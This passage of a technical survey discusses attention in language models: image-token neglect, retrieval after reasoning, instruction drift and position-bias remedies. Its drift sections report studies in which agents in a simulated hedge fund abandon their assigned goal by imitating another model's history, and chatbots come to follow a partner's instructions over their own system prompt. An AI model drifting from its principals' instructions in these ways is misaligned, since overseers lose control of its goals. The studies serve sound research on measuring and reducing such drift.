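In models that accept images, the image enters the context as hundreds or thousands of tokens. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were built from. The reasoning models more often described things that were not in the image. In the paper's examples, longer reasoning also reduced attention to the image tokens.

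*Look on Demand* (2026) attributes this decline to dilution by the generated text. But Liu and colleagues found that attention to the written instruction increased as attention to the image fell. Dilution should reduce both, so it can't be the only cause. Accuracy first rose with reasoning length and then fell. It peaked at a longer length for mathematics than for questions about what an image shows.

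In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) later tested whether the loss of attention matters. In eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens. They deleted every image token partway through the output, which removed up to 59% of the prompt with only a very small loss of accuracy, and up to 65% on video tasks with no loss.

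By then, the models had apparently extracted most of what they needed from the image. The remaining tokens kept their stored keys and values, so they could still relay information from it. Low attention late in an output can therefore mean that the model no longer needs the source. Some tasks may still require attending to the image again, and average scores may not show this. Both *Remember-R1* (2026) and *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) treat the decline as forgetting and train models to counter it.

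### Finding a fact after reasoning

Some tasks require the model to return to the prompt late in its output. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested this with a large dictionary of keys and values in the prompt. In one version of the task, the prompt named the key to look up. In the other, the model had to solve a mathematics problem to obtain the key. All five models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, retrieved the value much less accurately when they had to solve the problem first, although they solved the mathematics well. The gap appeared at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

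Dilution is an unlikely explanation for this gap. If attention were uniform, adding 500 tokens of reasoning to a prompt of 32,000 would lower each prompt token's share by only about 1.5%. Identifying the right key was not the models' main problem either, since they often still produced a wrong value when the researchers inserted the correct key and the exact text leading up to the value. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that related text in the reasoning interferes with copying, but they did not test this directly.

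As a remedy, they trained models to quote evidence from the context in their own text before using it, with software that allows only exact quotations at those points. On the task that combines mathematics and retrieval, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 23.0% to 97.6% in short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones. The training included examples of the same task, so quotation may not explain all of the improvement.

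Removing old reasoning can also help. *Free()* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 0% on complex tasks that needed more than 80,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 50% when an added module periodically deleted redundant steps. This is better evidence that accumulated text does harm than a comparison between easy and hard problems. But deletion raises the prompt's share of attention, removes competing text and shortens the context at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

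### Why agents still attend mostly to the prompt

*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) seems to contradict the idea that the prompt's influence fades. The study examined models that write a chain of thought and then choose an action in simulated households, science experiments and software tools. While generating the action, the models gave nearly 80% of their attention to the prompt and only about 20% to the reasoning they had just written.

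The share formula resolves most of the contradiction. Under uniform attention, a prompt of 2,000 tokens followed by 500 tokens of reasoning would receive 80% of the attention. In the household and science tasks, the software also builds a new prompt for every action, containing the task description, recent observations and previous actions, so $t$ resets to zero each time.

Over half of the positions with the highest attention are in the prompt, but this doesn't support the paper's claim that the prompt dominates by more than its length implies. If the prompt makes up 80% of the tokens, about 80% of randomly chosen positions would be in it.

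Their behavioural evidence is stronger. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action, models more often kept the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone as training progressed. Reasoning still improved the models' choices, but its advantage over acting without reasoning did not grow with training. With short prompts, such as mathematics and medical questions, training did not make the answers with and without reasoning more similar, which suggests that the length of agent prompts matters.

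The "prompt" in this study includes the recent history, so none of this shows that an agent's original instructions keep their influence. If the task description takes up 50 of the 2,000 prompt tokens in the example, uniform attention gives the whole prompt 80% and the task description 2%.

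## How far attention explains drift over many steps

As a conversation or an agent's record of actions grows, a model's behaviour can drift from its instructions or the current facts. Fading attention to the instructions may contribute, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is the main cause. The content of the history often affects drift more than its length does.

Attention is always involved in drift in a loose sense, because only attention moves information between tokens. Experiments can test the narrower claim that an instruction loses its effect because it is far back in the context or because too much other text shares the softmax.

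### Falling adherence in chatbots

In an early test, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). Each copy had its own system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers swapped the partner's message for a test question, and a short program scored the reply's adherence to the system prompt from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, average adherence gradually fell, and the tested copy began to follow its partner's instructions.

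Attention was measured separately, in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between turns. Uniform dilution can't explain this pattern, because it would lower the share with every new token, whoever wrote it. The conversation partner's text, which enters the context between replies, seems to draw more attention away from the prompt than the model's own text does.

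To counter the decline, Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax. If the system prompt has a share $\pi$ of a head's attention, the method changes it to

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1,$$

and scales down the other weights so that the total is still one. With $k = 1/2$, a share of 10% becomes 32%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its prompts better but lost some accuracy on MMLU. For the same loss, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better in later rounds.

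The researchers say their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together. The intervention doesn't show that falling attention causes drift either. Boosting attention to the prompt could reduce drift whatever the cause, because the prompt would then outweigh other influences, such as the partner's style.

### What the rival explanations predict

Four other explanations also fit a fall in adherence:

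- **Imitation:** the model continues the pattern of behaviour in its context, whoever produced it.
- **Error feedback:** the model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely.
- **Ambiguity:** the instruction never settled what to do in a situation that comes up later.
- **Premature commitment:** the model answers before it has all the information, then builds on that answer.

The explanations make different predictions about three changes to the context.

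| Cause | Remove errors but keep the length | Repeat the instruction at the end | Replace the history with another of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Little change | Large improvement | Little change |
| Imitation | Improvement | Limited improvement | Behaviour follows the new history |
| Error feedback | Improvement | Limited improvement | Accuracy depends on the errors in the new history |
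| Ambiguity | Little change | Little change unless the wording is clearer | Behaviour may follow the reading that the history suggests |
| Premature commitment | Improvement if the early answer goes | Limited improvement | Improvement if the new history has no early answer |

Deleting the history, like deleting old reasoning, changes too much at once to separate these causes.

### Repeating the instruction

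Reminders often reduce drift. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns and met it again after a reminder on the fourth. So few turns can dilute attention only a little, however, and the user had also made conflicting requests about style. The reminder may have worked by making clear which request had priority.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reminders reduce drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. AI judges rated the student's symptoms on a standard questionnaire. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%.

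If fading attention explained the drift, the reminders should have helped more, but each one applied only to the next reply. On the fixed schedule, they covered three of the student's 14 replies, so the other 11 could still have drifted even if the reminders had fully corrected those three.

A third method reduced drift by 87% by having another model compare the student's recent behaviour with its starting level and write a specific correction. This suggests that telling a model what to change works better than making the original instruction more visible. But the corrections relied on the same judges and questionnaire that measured the outcome, which may have inflated the effect.

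### Replacing the history

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

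where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it. If the fund is fully invested, drift is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. The models' own histories and the inherited one were both 30 steps long, so the number of steps can't explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted only after taking over. This fits imitation better than fading attention, although all the takeovers in this test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run.

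In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the thinking version usually switched to the new goal. The new goal was in the same place for both versions, so distance alone did not make it unusable.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including existing holdings, to serve it. In a longer test, some models invested new money correctly but kept the stocks they had inherited, which counts as drift under the formula. Models can also disregard a system prompt when almost no text separates it from the current step. The Gemini models mostly followed the user when a user message immediately after the system prompt contradicted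 it.

Menon and colleagues did not measure attention, but in a test where the goal changed partway through, they found more drift after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one. The longer phase also contained more actions that served the old goal, so both imitation and dilution predict the increase.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of past errors from the effect of length more cleanly. The prompt assigns a number to each of a set of words, and at every turn the model adds the number for a given word to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's past answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and tested the model at turn 100. An answer counts as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total is wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later answers wrong.

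With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is consistent with dilution. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfectly accurate. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. Length can't explain this effect, because the history was equally long in each case.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will make more errors when its earlier answers contain many errors. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were unaffected, even when every past answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers. Another is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so they worked through each turn from scratch.

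### Clearing the history

Agents often do better when software deletes most of their history. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, let the history grow to 12 rounds and then kept only the latest one. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score on eight simulated tasks from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds did not improve any of these averages.

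In the final layer, the agent's own earlier replies received more attention as the history grew and the system prompt received less, while the user's messages kept a steady share. Much of the attention to earlier replies lined up by position, so that the tenth token of a new reply attended to tokens near the tenth in older ones. We would expect this pattern from a model that copies its earlier behaviour.

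Next, Wan and colleagues trained models to prefer the actions the models would choose with a short history. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the lined-up attention by 11% and raised the score with a full history from 54.4 to 59.0. Llama-3.1-8B's score barely changed, at 47.9. The researchers describe the link between this attention pattern and imitation as an association. Training can change more than attention, so Qwen's improvement doesn't establish causation.

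*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models that search for answers over many steps. In longer searches, the models more often gave up or gave uncertain, wrong answers, long before their context windows were full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs in one of these ways on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions.

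Longer searches, like longer chains of reasoning, tend to involve harder questions. To look beyond difficulty, the researchers used an AI judge to label steps that showed repeated failure or no progress. Searches with more of these steps ended inconclusively more often than others of similar length, and longer searches did so more often than shorter ones with a similar share of these steps. Both patterns could still reflect differences in difficulty, but when a model failed on a question it usually answered correctly, the search also often ended inconclusively.

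Asking the models to continue searching barely helped, lowering GLM-4.7's rate to 57.8%. Changing the context had a much larger effect. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp, with the first three columns given as percentages of runs.

| Context | Correct | Inconclusive | No answer | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Old tool results discarded at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
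| Summarised at 64,000 tokens | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 41.7 |
| Summarised at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |

Summarising at 32,000 tokens cut inconclusive endings by 51 points, but correct answers rose by only 11.6 points. Most of the other runs ended without an answer. The models also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the accuracy gain may come from extra searching.

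Discarding old tool results reduced inconclusive endings by 34 points, even though the model's own account of its failed attempts stayed in the context. Imitation of that account therefore can't be the only cause on this test. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, discarding tool results lowered the rate only from 23.6% to 22.2%, while summarising lowered it to 0.9%. The model's own reasoning may have been the larger problem there. Xia and colleagues did not measure attention, and none of their methods removed the failed attempts while keeping the context the same length.

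### Acting on outdated facts

An agent can also act on an old version of a fact when the current version is in its context. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, call this state drift. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on questions about past conversations from a version of the LongMemEval benchmark in which the prompt contains all the necessary evidence. The model got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and AI judges from two model families both classed 16 of these failures as state drift. That is 44% of the failures but 5% of the questions. Human annotators attributed fewer failures to drift than the AI judges did.

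The judges' agreement on why the model had used the wrong value was close to chance. The researchers therefore built StateMemBench, a set of conversations in which facts are revised and shortcuts, such as trusting the most frequent value, give the wrong answer. With the full conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of 322 questions correctly. It scored 13.2% on conversations of about 3,000 tokens and 17.4% on those of 7,000 to 15,000 tokens. Fading attention would predict lower accuracy on the longer conversations, although the two sets contain different scenarios.

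Models scored 15 to 32 points higher on StateMemBench when they listed each value's revisions in order before answering than when they wrote general notes of similar length. Both methods put relevant text near the end of the context, so nearness alone can't explain the difference. The ordered list may still help attention by separating the current value from competing values, but Fan and colleagues did not measure attention.

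### Answering too early

Models can perform worse in a conversation even before much text has built up. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. For example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then says he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and later adds that some melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

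Performance fell even in conversations of two turns, where dilution can hardly matter. Models often filled gaps with assumptions, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after learning more. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that could test this explanation directly by replacing one of the model's replies in a finished conversation and replaying the user's later messages.

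*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) controls for the number of turns. Models scored 0.778 when they received the final request in a single turn, 0.734 when that request came first and the user only confirmed it for many turns, and 0.469 when the user's wishes changed over the same number of turns. Extra turns therefore account for at most 0.044 of the 0.309 drop. The rest arises when older requests compete with the current one.

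### Bias and random error

A bias pushes every step in the same direction, while independent random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each step shifts a result by +1 or −1. The table compares equal chances of +1 and −1 with a bias that gives +1 a probability of 0.6. The spread is the standard deviation across runs.

| Steps | Average shift, no bias | Spread, no bias | Average shift, bias | Spread, bias |
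|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9.8 |
| 400 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 19.6 |

The shift caused by bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread caused by random errors grows only with the square root of that number. A small bias that is hard to detect over 25 steps can therefore exceed the random spread after 400. Averaging many runs removes the random part but leaves the bias.

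Imitation can produce a third pattern. If the first step is randomly +1 or −1 and every later step copies it, half the runs end at +100 after 100 steps and half at −100. The average shift is zero, but the spread is 100, compared with 10 if the steps were independent. A large spread between runs can therefore occur even when each run is pushed strongly in one direction.

Some tasks fail at the first mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, Sinha and colleagues show that the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is about

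$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps when $p = 0.99$ and 693 when $p = 0.999$. Error feedback can't shorten this horizon because it begins only after the first mistake, but it matters in tasks that continue after a mistake. The experiments measured how often models made errors, not whether the totals were too high or too low.

The other studies measured different mixtures of bias and random error. Li and colleagues found bias, since the average model moved towards its partner's instructions. Laban and Hayashi mainly found more variation between runs. Performance in the best runs fell only slightly, but the gap between the best and worst runs grew a lot. Fading attention to the first message should affect most runs similarly, so it doesn't explain this result well.

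Menon and colleagues found drift towards a specific rival goal, with large differences between runs. But their score can't fall below zero, so random mistakes by a model that starts at zero would also raise the average. Fan and colleagues provide clearer evidence that errors lean in a particular direction. With the full conversation in context, about 206 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 274 wrong answers on StateMemBench matched the specific error the researchers had predicted. They ran each test only once, so their results don't show how much answers vary between runs.

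## What happens when attention is redistributed

Moving attention towards the evidence often makes a model more accurate, by up to 15 percentage points in one study. But similar changes have made some models much worse, and the gains don't prove that misplaced attention caused the original errors.

If misplaced attention causes an error, moving it back should correct the error, but the correction doesn't show that position bias misplaced the attention. Suppose a model gives the evidence 30% of its attention and a similar passage 35%, and answers from the similar passage. Raising the evidence's share to 60% would probably correct the answer, even though the competing passage caused the error, not the position of the evidence. An improvement is a stronger sign of position bias if the intervention changes only the positional part of attention, doesn't rely on knowing where the answer is, and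 helps most in the positions where the model was weakest. A control also helps, as when Xiang boosted attention to text other than the prompt.

Scalable-Softmax, sparse attention and learned sinks also redistribute attention, but they target dilution or idle heads. Several other methods target position directly.

### Subtracting the positional part

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, treat the attention that a document receives as the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position:

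$$\mathrm{Attn}(d,k) = \mathrm{rel}(d) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}(d,k)$ is the average weight on the tokens of document $d$ at position $k$ when the model predicts the first word of its answer. To estimate the bonus, the researchers put the same dummy document at each position in turn. Its relevance never changes, so any difference in its attention must come from position. They then subtract the dummy's attention from the real document's to estimate the real document's relevance.

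For example, suppose an irrelevant document A comes first and the evidence, document B, is in the middle. The weights are in thousandths.

| Document | Raw attention | Dummy text in the same position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| B, middle | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The corrected values rank B above A, reversing the order from raw attention. The method then redistributes the documents' combined attention by applying a softmax to the corrected values. At a temperature of 1 in these units, A gets 23% of the total and B gets 77%. If the documents are equally long, A's weight falls from 5.0 to 2.0 and B's rises from 3.5 to 6.5.

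The additive formula is an approximation. In a test with Vicuna-7B, when one document received more attention at one position than at another, a second document did too in 83% of comparisons. A multiplicative formula fitted almost as well.

Even so, the correction makes it much easier to identify the relevant document from the model's attention. When the document containing the evidence was in the middle of 20, it was among the top three by raw attention for 21% of questions, compared with 15% by chance. After the correction, this rose to 68%. The model's attention evidently reflected relevance, but the effect of position hid it.

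Hsieh and colleagues applied the redistribution to Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B on two sets of questions, with 10 or 20 documents. When the evidence was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points. The method needs roughly one extra pass through the model for each document position, which makes it slow for long lists.

This is fairly good evidence that attention matters, because the method doesn't need to know which document holds the answer. It is weaker evidence that position was the problem. Accuracy was higher with calibration in 22 of 24 comparisons, so it usually rose even when the evidence was already in a favoured position, where removing a positional bonus should lower it. The softmax may explain this, because it also concentrates attention on the documents that seem most relevant, which could help even a model with no position bias. An experiment that removed the bonus without this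 sharpening would separate the two effects.

Later work applies the idea to embedding models, which turn a document into a single vector for search and often represent its opening better than the rest. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) divides the document into blocks of equal size and gives each block the same total attention, while keeping the relative weights within each block. This takes two passes, regardless of the number of blocks.

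*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) adds a setting that mixes the original and equalised attention. A moderate setting worked better than full equalisation, because stronger equalisation hurt searches for text early in a document more than it helped searches for late text. Redistribution can also do harm that has little to do with which part of the document it favours. The token that summarises the document attends partly to itself, and fixing that share without regard to the model's original value lowered a combined score by up to 10.36 points.

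*DySCO* (2026) scales attention while a language model generates its answer. It relies on a type of retrieval head identified by how much attention the head gives to relevant context.

### Moving documents to where attention is high

A simpler approach is to reorder the documents without changing the model. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models and measured how much attention each document received from the question's tokens. Documents at the beginning and end of the list received more than those in the middle, even though the list was only part of the prompt.

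This U-shape disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" from a prompt with 20 documents. The causal mask and positional encoding worked the same way in both versions of the prompt, so they can't produce this U-shape without some cue to where documents begin and end. But punctuation often acts as an attention sink, so removing it may also have changed attention for reasons unrelated to document boundaries.

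The AttnRank method first averages the attention each position receives in the model's first layer over about 400 sample prompts. For each new question, it puts the document that the search system ranks as most relevant in the position with the most attention, the second most relevant in the position with the next most, and so on. Attention needs to be measured only once per model, and answering takes no longer than before. But the method requires access to attention weights, which most commercial models don't provide.

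The table shows accuracy in per cent with five documents, averaged over the ten models. Both question sets require combining facts from several documents.

| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

AttnRank scored about two points higher than random order, but putting the most relevant document last achieved nearly half of that gain on HotpotQA and almost all of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For InternLM3-8B, putting the most relevant document first beat AttnRank by 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 1.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

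The changes in attention were small too. In nine of the models, the average weight on tokens in relevant documents rose from 0.0222 in random order to 0.0236 with AttnRank. Even in random order, relevant documents received almost four times as much attention as irrelevant ones, so content mattered far more than position in these short lists. This helps explain why Cuconasu and colleagues found no significant benefit from reordering.

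Yi and colleagues also tried all six orders of two relevant documents and one irrelevant one. Accuracy was higher when the relevant documents received the most attention. But moving a document also changes its distance from the question and which other documents can attend to it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention. They also offer a proof that more attention to the correct document makes the correct answer more likely, but the proof assumes that documents have non-overlapping representations and that attending to the correct one pushes the output towards the answer, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

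### Scaling RoPE layer by layer

Changing a model's position signals alters attention without moving any text. Dividing every position by a factor $s$ before RoPE's rotation makes tokens seem closer together. With $s = 1.5$, a passage 3,000 tokens back gets the rotation normally used for a distance of 2,000.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, give each layer its own scaling factor between 1 and 2. Trying every combination for 32 layers would be impossible, so they require the factors to follow a smooth curve defined by four points. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters and combines the best curves, scoring each one by the model's accuracy on about 200 examples with the answer at the start, middle or end. The search takes three to four hours on four H100 processors, but it doesn't slow down the model's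 answers afterward.

With 20 documents, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 63.0% to 66.4%. When the evidence was in the middle, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.2%, and the gap between the best and worst positions shrank from 10.8 points to 6.6. Vicuna-7B's average on an identifier lookup task rose from 79.6% to 92.1%. (The paper gives the starting average as 80.9%, which doesn't match its results by position.) Most side effects were small, such as Vicuna's 0.9-point loss on MMLU, but Vicuna's score on one summarisation test fell from 18.42 to 14.39.

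The gap between positions also shrank, which makes this better evidence about position bias than a higher average alone. But the algorithm selected factors for accuracy, not for even attention, so it could have found a setting that helps for some other reason. Lv and colleagues report that larger factors increase attention to the middle of the context. If that explained the whole gain, giving every layer the average factor should work almost as well. For Vicuna, this uniform factor produced about three quarters of the gain on identifiers but only 0.5 of the 3.7 points gained on questions with 10 documents.

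### Scaling one number in each token's representation

Information about position also reaches attention through the tokens' representations. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested this by having Mistral-7B look up one identifier among 50 key-value pairs. In an early group of layers, they changed the attention mask so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to one another and to the first token of the prompt. Attention to that pair then rose in the later layers, which they had not changed, and accuracy also rose. When the correct pair was in the middle, it received almost as much attention as when it was at the start.

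The researchers conclude that the causal mask adds positional information to the representations, and that later layers use this information. However, the altered mask also kept content from the other pairs out of the pair's representation. That alone might make the pair easier to match, and Kiya and colleagues found that a token that attends only to itself can become a sink. The improvement appeared at every position, which fits this alternative explanation.

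Yu and colleagues also found individual entries in the representation, called channels, whose average value rises or falls steadily with position, such as channel 213 in Mistral-7B. When they subtracted 0.3 from this channel in one pair's tokens, that pair received more attention than the first pair, whether or not the altered pair was the correct one.

To use this as a remedy, the researchers look for channels that change smoothly with position and choose the best of ten candidates using 100 lookup examples, which takes about ten minutes. They then multiply that channel by a factor such as 0 or −1 in the model's middle layers, changing only the queries and keys that determine where the last token attends. With Llama-2-7B, running time rose from 22 to 32 minutes for long lookup prompts and from 14 to 15 minutes for questions about documents.

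The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five positions of the evidence. Each question comes with 20 documents, and the lookup task has 140 pairs. The last column gives results for Ms-PoE, an earlier method that scales RoPE differently in each head.

| Model | Questions, original | Questions, one channel scaled | Lookup, original | Lookup, one channel scaled | Lookup, Ms-PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
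| Llama-2-7B | 31.3 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.1 | 49.3 | 71.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5 | 60.9 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 28.0 | 34.6 | 82.3 | 97.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 56.8 | 58.3 | 79.6 | 92.5 | 2.2 |
| MPT-30B | 47.4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 65.9 | not applicable |

Scaling one channel helped most of these models, including MPT-30B, which uses ALiBi instead of RoPE. But it lowered Llama-2-13B's score on the lookup task by 17 points, even though it helped that model answer questions. Ms-PoE made Gemma and Qwen almost useless at looking up identifiers. Heads that match content also depend on RoPE's rotations, so a change meant to weaken position bias can disrupt retrieval.

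A higher average doesn't always mean less position bias. On the questions, scaling the channel raised Llama-2-7B's average by 9.3 points, but the gap between its best and worst positions grew from 14.4 to 18.2 points. Vicuna-7B's average rose by only 3.3 points, while its gap fell from 24.6 to 12.6, partly because its score fell by 6.6 points when the evidence came first. On LongBench, a broader set of long-context tasks, average scores changed little for most models.

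Yu and colleagues tested the effect of attention more directly by doubling the attention weights on the correct pair while the model ran. Accuracy improved when that pair was in the middle. This shows that more attention can correct some errors, but the researchers had to know which pair was correct, so the test can't show why the pair had received little attention.

### Training attention towards content

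*FocuSFT* tries to change attention permanently through fine-tuning. Its premise is that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model little about the middle of long texts because the model barely attends to them while it learns. Each training step therefore has two stages. The first adds small temporary matrices to some of the feed-forward layers and adjusts them twice to predict the response in the current example. The second updates the model itself with these matrices in place, then discards them. During training, context tokens can attend to one another in both directions, while response tokens still attend only to earlier tokens.

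In one 4,096-token example, context content received 13.5% of attention with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% with *FocuSFT*. The share on the first five tokens fell from 30.1% to 0.06%. These figures describe attention during training. The benchmarks used an ordinary causal mask, so the model may distribute its attention differently on them.

The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-7B on BABILong, a benchmark of simple reasoning problems whose facts are hidden in long texts. All versions of the model were trained on the same 3,000 examples of at most 4,096 tokens.

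| Training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary matrices only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (*FocuSFT*) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The paper credits two-way attention with removing the sink, but two-way attention alone lowered accuracy at every length. The temporary matrices provided most of the gain even with an ordinary causal mask, so removing the sink can't be the main reason for the improvement. The matrices may still direct attention towards content, as the paper proposes. But they also change what the model learns from each example in other ways, and the paper doesn't separately report attention for the version with the causal mask.

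Training took 1.71 times as long, with no overhead afterwards. The benefit was largest when the model had to connect several facts, but on questions that required only one, accuracy at 16,000 tokens fell from 57% to 52%.

### Right attention, wrong answer

Position bias can also arise when a model attends to the right material. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang et al., 2026) gave models several images and a caption, and asked for the number of the matching image. With eight images, LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh 49% of the time and never chose the fourth, so its accuracy was 98.9% when the correct image was seventh and zero when it was fourth.

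The researchers averaged the attention weights over five examples in which the fourth image was correct. Attention peaked at the fourth image, but the model gave the highest probability to the third. Five examples is a small sample, and a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the output. Still, if the model already attends most to the correct image, increasing that attention is unlikely to fix the error.

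Xian and colleagues leave attention unchanged and correct the output. To measure the bias, they rotate the order of the images in a few examples, so that the correct one appears once in every position, and record how often the model chooses each number. For a new question, they use the model's attention to estimate which image is correct, after correcting for how much it usually attends to each position. They then divide the output probabilities by the bias expected for that image. They report accuracy more than 40% higher than with other methods, using as few as five examples to measure the bias.

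### Remedies outside the model

Rotation can also correct a single answer without any access to attention. The user runs the model on several orders and averages the probability it gives to each document or option:

$$\bar P(d) = \frac1K \sum_{r=1}^{K} P(d \mid \text{order } r).$$

Suppose a model favours the second of two options. It gives the correct option a probability of 0.45 when that option is first and 0.75 when it is second. It gets the first order wrong, but the average is 0.60, so the combined answer is correct. With 20 documents, 20 rotations put each document in every position once, while trying every order would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ runs. However, rotations mostly keep the same documents next to each other, so they can't remove effects that depend on a document's neighbours.

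Averaging over 20 rotations takes about as much compute as the calibration by Hsieh and colleagues. The averaging works on the output, so it can reduce position bias whether the bias comes from attention or from a later step. Its success therefore wouldn't show which one caused the bias.

Repeating the question takes much less compute but is less reliable. Hsieh and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, yet Vicuna-7B still showed a U-shaped attention pattern and relied too heavily on the first document. This agrees with the original 20-passage experiment, where repetition helped with looking up identifiers but barely changed the curve for documents.

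Trimming the context is often easier than correcting how the model uses it. Cuconasu and colleagues found that, with good search methods, passages beyond about the tenth mostly added irrelevant text. Removing those passages, like deleting an agent's history, changes too much at once to show what caused any improvement. Trimming also relies on the search system to rank useful passages highly. If the only useful passage ranks twelfth, a limit of ten removes it, and redistributing attention can't recover it.
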